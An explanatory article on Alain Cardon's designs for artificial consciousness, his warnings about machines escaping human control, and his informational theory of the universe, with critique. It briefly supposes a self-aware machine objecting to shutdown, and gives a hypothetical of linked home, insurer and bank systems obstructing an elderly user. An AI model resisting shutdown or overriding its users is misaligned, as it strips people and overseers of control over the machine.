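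No running version of the full design is known, however. The table of contents of Cardon and Itmi's book lists no chapter or section on an implementation or test results, which is odd for the first volume in a series about reliability. Itmi's entry for the book in HAL, the French open archive, gives only the reference, with no program attached. The Aibo program is still the closest thing to a test, but it came ten years before the minimal self and can't show that the later design works.

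A traffic simulation would have been a practical way to test Cardon and Itmi's design. Other researchers have simulated traffic lights that follow simple rules without communicating directly, and found that the lights organise themselves and cut waiting times compared with conventional control. Ericsson's *Avoiding gridlock using cognitive architecture and smart traffic management systems* describes a project with the University of Campinas that was closer to Cardon's approach. It used a cognitive architecture, a program modelled on how minds work, to manage the lights of a simulated city, though the design was different from Cardon and Itmi's.

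Cardon and Itmi define a complex system as one whose behaviour nobody can infer from its parts. If their machine fits that definition, having 21 workable algorithms doesn't establish whether the whole will settle on sensible aims, or on any aims before the ambulance arrives. To find out, somebody would have to run it through a few hundred simulated match days, alongside a controller that only counts cars, and compare the queues.

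## Later books and warnings about machines beyond human control, 2018 onward

After his book with Itmi, Cardon published *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* in August 2018, which presents a larger theory rather than a working program. The first of its two chapters, 112 pages long, is about how people generate thoughts and come to feel them. The second, 84 pages long, is about rebuilding that process with software agents. In the introduction, Cardon warns that people could lose control of such machines.

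### Freud's three parts and a fourth

Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, at first divided the mind into three parts. The conscious holds what a person is aware of at the moment. The preconscious holds what they could call to mind, such as their own phone number, and the unconscious holds wishes and memories that the mind keeps out of awareness. Cardon applies this division to both people and machines and adds a fourth part, the organisational layer, which joins the other three. He complains that very few researchers have tried to combine Freud's account with neuroscience and computer science.

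The design may owe less to Freud than this suggests. In the French edition, Cardon calls the lowest part the "non-conscient", whereas the usual French word for Freud's unconscious is "inconscient". Most psychologists accept that much mental processing happens outside awareness. Freud's more disputed claim was that people repress what they can't bear to know, and a robot looking for its charger has no obvious need for repression. An engineer probably gets little more from Freud here than a division of labour in which some agents form the current thought, others stand ready, and most work unnoticed.

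The organisational layer, which is harder to picture, comes from Cardon's attempt to join two ways of modelling a mind. A bottom-up modeller starts with a huge number of small connected parts and asks how they come to represent, say, a dog. A top-down modeller starts with an ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts in which a dog is a mammal, a pet and something that may bite, and asks how to organise this knowledge. Cardon wants one kind of component to do both jobs and to keep itself organised at every scale. The layer therefore seems to be more the control that the components exercise over one another than a separate fourth part of the system.

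He gets there through two models. One separates the components that carry meaning from those that control them, which include the regulators described in Marchais and Cardon. The other merges the two kinds into what he calls generating forms. The merger goes beyond the designs of 2006 and 2016, which kept the agents that build a thought apart from those that steer it and so raised the question of what controls the steering agents.

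The merger makes the system harder to inspect, because if every component both carries meaning and controls its neighbours, an engineer has no obvious place to look. With the 2006 robot, an engineer could at least look at the morphological agents, which were designed to register the shape of the robot's activity.

### From an aim to a felt thought

Cardon thinks it would be absurd to treat a thought like a washing machine's cycle, which begins in one state and ends in another, because the psychic system never returns to a starting point and forms each thought partly from earlier ones. He uses the term "co-activity" for the way the system's elements change as they communicate. When one sends information or energy to another, the exchange alters both.

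Cardon holds that every conscious act needs a more or less definite aim. If a man is about to leave for work and can't find his keys, his aim is to find them. This aim activates groups of neurons that each carry a feature of meaning, such as "keys", "last night", "rain" and "coat". In the machine, agents take the place of these groups.

The groups activate one another and combine into larger ones. "Last night", "rain" and "coat" might join to form "came home wet", while "car" drops out because nothing supports it. The larger groups combine in turn until the whole briefly holds a stable shape, which represents the keys in the pocket of the wet coat. Controlling forces then act on this shape and extract its overall meaning. Cardon places the feeling here because he considers a conscious experience to be the system's grasp of its own construction at the moment it becomes coherent. The system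 stores the shape and uses it to build the next thought, presumably about where the coat is.

In this account, memory stores shapes rather than parts. The man rebuilds his idea of the keys slightly differently each time he thinks of them, whereas a dictionary's entry for "key" stays the same. This fits psychologists' finding that people partly reconstruct a memory each time they recall it.

The account of feeling is weaker. Cardon describes what happens when a thought becomes coherent and says that this is the experience, so the objection that the process could run without any experience still applies. He does commit himself to a condition that a neuroscientist could check in people, though. If an experimenter flashes a word so briefly that volunteers see it only half the time, Cardon's theory implies that a short-lived stable pattern should form in the brain when they see the word but not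 when they don't.

A positive result would not favour Cardon's theory over its rivals. In *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, Elamrani (2025) surveys attempts to build conscious machines and emphasises two other approaches. In a global workspace, information becomes conscious when the system makes it available to all its parts at once. In an attention schema, the system has a simplified model of its own attention. Cardon's theory resembles both, because in it a thought spreads across many scales and the system grasps that thought as its own. A brief stable pattern would fit a global workspace about as well as it would fit Cardon's theory.

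In the chapter on the machine, Cardon goes further than the minimal self of 2016. He gives an algorithm for producing a series of thoughts on a chosen theme and discusses how the system could represent time. He also connects anxiety with what he calls the feeling of existing, and states a principle of continuity for the system's existence. A feeling of existing might be useful to a robot, since a machine that represents itself as lasting can plan for the future, but it might also give the machine a reason to object to being switched off.

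### What he warned about

Cardon set out his warnings in the introductions to the 2016 and 2018 books. Whether he developed them in essays or interviews is unknown.

The 2016 warning is mild. Cardon and Itmi say that scientists will have to decide whether to create such systems and whether to let the public use them. They hope "such developments will be applied in very ethical fields," but don't say which fields. Earlier in the same introduction, they treat dependence on human operators, as with drones, as a limitation to overcome.

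Two years later Cardon was more worried, and he began with devices people already owned. He thinks people are wrong to still see themselves as the designers and supervisors of their machines and as the ones who make the decisions. He describes a person using a tablet as being "chez" the tablet, French for being at someone's home, rather than on it. The tablet contacts distant systems, gives unrequested advice and refines its profile of the user as a consumer.

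He then says that designers could give intentional thoughts, desires and needs to any system with processors and memory. Such systems could surround their users with procedures that the users can no longer control. The English edition uses "inundate", but the French verb is "envelopper" (to wrap), which suggests something slower and less noticeable than a flood.

In an invented example, an old woman wants to turn her heating down from 21 degrees to 18. The heating system checks with her insurer's system, which charges less if the house stays above 19. The insurer's system then consults her health monitor, which requires her to fill in a questionnaire, and the questionnaire requires a password from her bank. Each program has a reason for each step and none refuses an order, but after forty minutes she gives up and the house stays at 21.

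Ordinary software, without any desires or feelings, could already do this to her. But the insurer's rule about 19 degrees was written by a person and could be deleted by one. In Cardon's design, the system forms its own aims from the interactions of thousands of agents, so there may be no such rule to delete. An engineer who wanted to help the woman would have to change the balance of the whole system without being sure it would work. Cardon doesn't spell it out this way, but his worry is therefore more specific than a general complaint about intrusive gadgets.

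Cardon warns about what the machine might do to its users. This danger comes from the system's own aims and its connections, and would be no greater if the machine felt its thoughts. Such feeling would raise a separate question about what people owe the machine.

Cardon doesn't call for a ban in either introduction. In 2018 he says that anyone who develops these systems has to consider how people will use them, and he accepts that this could lead to a justified decision not to build them. He wants people to face the question now, but he doesn't say what would justify such a decision. He returns to the fate of these systems in a section of about three pages just before the conclusion. Its title in the English edition, "The final fate of systems endowed with artificial consciousness", sounds like a threat, but Cardon's French word was "finalité", which normally means purpose.

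### Designing what he warned against

Cardon spent twenty years designing a machine and then suggested that perhaps nobody should build it. This seems odd, but he can reasonably argue that modelling an artificial mind is science and comes before any technology. The model may clarify how human minds work even if nobody builds the machine, and people can't sensibly debate a machine that nobody has described. His case is also stronger because no full version is known to exist.

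But this defence leaves scientists to decide whether to build the machine, and others may make that decision instead. Cardon's publisher listed the 2018 book at 135 dollars, which a company or an army can afford. Publishing the designs is easier to defend the less workable they are. If the 2016 models are ready to build, as Cardon and Itmi claimed, publishing the algorithms was already a step towards building the machine.

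The design and the warning also conflict more directly. The aim in *Les nouveaux systèmes autonomes* was "autocontrôle total", total self-control, while in 2018 Cardon feared systems that people can't control. He could defend the design for a probe near Saturn, which can control itself without controlling anybody else. That defence is much weaker for a connected house, one of Cardon and Itmi's own examples. The house's "body" includes the heating and perhaps the front door, so a system that controls its body also controls how warm the old woman is and perhaps where she can go.

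Such systems also tend to unite, which makes this worse. If her heating system has joined with the insurer's and the bank's systems, replacing the thermostat won't solve the problem.

A designer could avoid much of the trouble by making the house less autonomous. It could still form representations, learn from experience and pursue its own aims, but a simple switch outside its control would cut the power, and a fixed rule would keep the front door under the woman's control. The house would be better to live in, though by Cardon and Itmi's standard it would no longer be fully autonomous.

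A ban on conscious machines would be harder to enforce than a rule about what machines can do. Elamrani distinguishes weak from strong artificial consciousness, roughly the difference between imitating consciousness and having it, and discusses the problem of evaluating what goes on inside an artificial system. An inspector who can't tell which kind a machine has can't enforce a ban on one of them. The inspector could, however, check whether a system sets its own aims or can join with other systems without permission. Cardon's designs would help with such checks because they identify the parts that would give a machine those abilities.

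### The universe as a multi-agent system

In the 2018 book, Cardon stated a "general organizational principle of living beings". He extended it to the rest of the universe in *Information Organization of the Universe and Living Things* (2021). His central hypothesis is that space, matter and life emerge from a layer of information beneath quantum particles. In his account, this layer contains fields of information powered by what he calls informational energy, which form stable structures instead of chaos at every scale under an organisational law.

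The story begins with a single generating element, which produces others that produce more in turn. Some become cells of empty space. Other, active ones communicate and group together to form particles, then atoms, molecules, stars and planets. On Earth, the law branches off and produces living things. In them, "morphological patterns" change how genes act, which allows evolution. These patterns also give human minds their basic drives.

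Much of this resembles Cardon's designs for artificial minds. In his account, the informational layer steers the whole universe by incentives, as evaluation agents steered other agents in his 2016 work. He also describes agents that form a hydrogen atom, a helium atom and then simple molecules such as helium hydride.

In his account of the universe's beginning, Cardon asks what existed before space and time. He answers that there was a "localized" informational system, defined "elsewhere", whose energy came from its "builders". It is hard to see how anything could be localised before there was space. The builders also need explaining at least as much as the universe does, and Cardon's introduction doesn't explain them.

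He is also unclear about what kind of information he means. He starts with the Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, which reads one symbol at a time from a tape and follows fixed rules such as "in state 1, if the symbol is 0, write 1 and go to state 2". Cardon says explaining the universe requires a different notion of information. Yet he also says an informational program can represent how the universe formed, and he models its elements as software agents. If those agents run on an ordinary computer, a Turing machine could do whatever they do, only more slowly. So either the familiar notion of information is enough, or the agents leave out what he wants to explain.

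### What would count as a test

To test the hypothesis, Cardon would have to derive something from it that a physicist or biologist could measure, and the atoms are a good place to start. Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes about 13.6 electronvolts of energy, and removing the first one from helium takes about 24.6. Quantum mechanics gives both figures. Physicists would have a strong reason to take the model seriously if Cardon's agents produced these figures without a programmer entering them, but agents that merely combine into something labelled "helium" would just illustrate what was already known.

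Cardon's account of gravity could also be tested. According to the publisher's summary of his book, gravity is an attraction that the informational envelopes of objects exert depending on their mass. His theory should at least reproduce Newton's result that two objects attract each other a quarter as strongly when the distance between them doubles, and it would have to differ from existing physics somewhere before an experiment could favour it. For example, a highly organised object might attract more strongly than a disordered one of the same mass. However, physicists have compared different metals falling in orbit and found that they fall at the same rate to within a few parts in a thousand trillion, which leaves very little room for the way matter is organised to make a difference.

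Cardon's boldest claim is that the informational fields operate much faster than light. If the fields can carry a message, a change in one laboratory should be detectable in another 300 kilometres away in less than a thousandth of a second, the time light takes to cover that distance. Relativity would then imply that some observers could see the message arrive before anyone had sent it, which is one reason physicists would want very good evidence. If the fields can't carry a message, Cardon would need some other way to detect them, since he also calls them totally invisible.

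For biology, it matters whether the morphological patterns guide evolution or merely redescribe it. If they guide it, useful mutations might turn up more often when an organism needs them. In 1943, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures of bacteria and exposed each to a virus. The number of resistant bacteria varied enormously between cultures, as it would if resistance had arisen by chance in earlier generations, before exposure. Cardon could say that his patterns work differently, but he would have to explain how, and what a biologist should expect to see.

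Cardon's introduction contains none of these predictions. He calls the model "an attempt to unify many scientific fields", which fairly describes its aim, but for now it is closer to a philosophical picture than to a theory in physics. It is unknown whether any physicist or biologist has responded to the book, or whether Cardon has published anything since.

He also hopes that understanding this kind of information will help people build ethical and peaceful societies through better communication. Even if the organisational law is real, it doesn't imply this, because armies also communicate and organise themselves well. His hope is also somewhat at odds with the 2018 introduction, where he worried partly about machines constantly communicating with one another.
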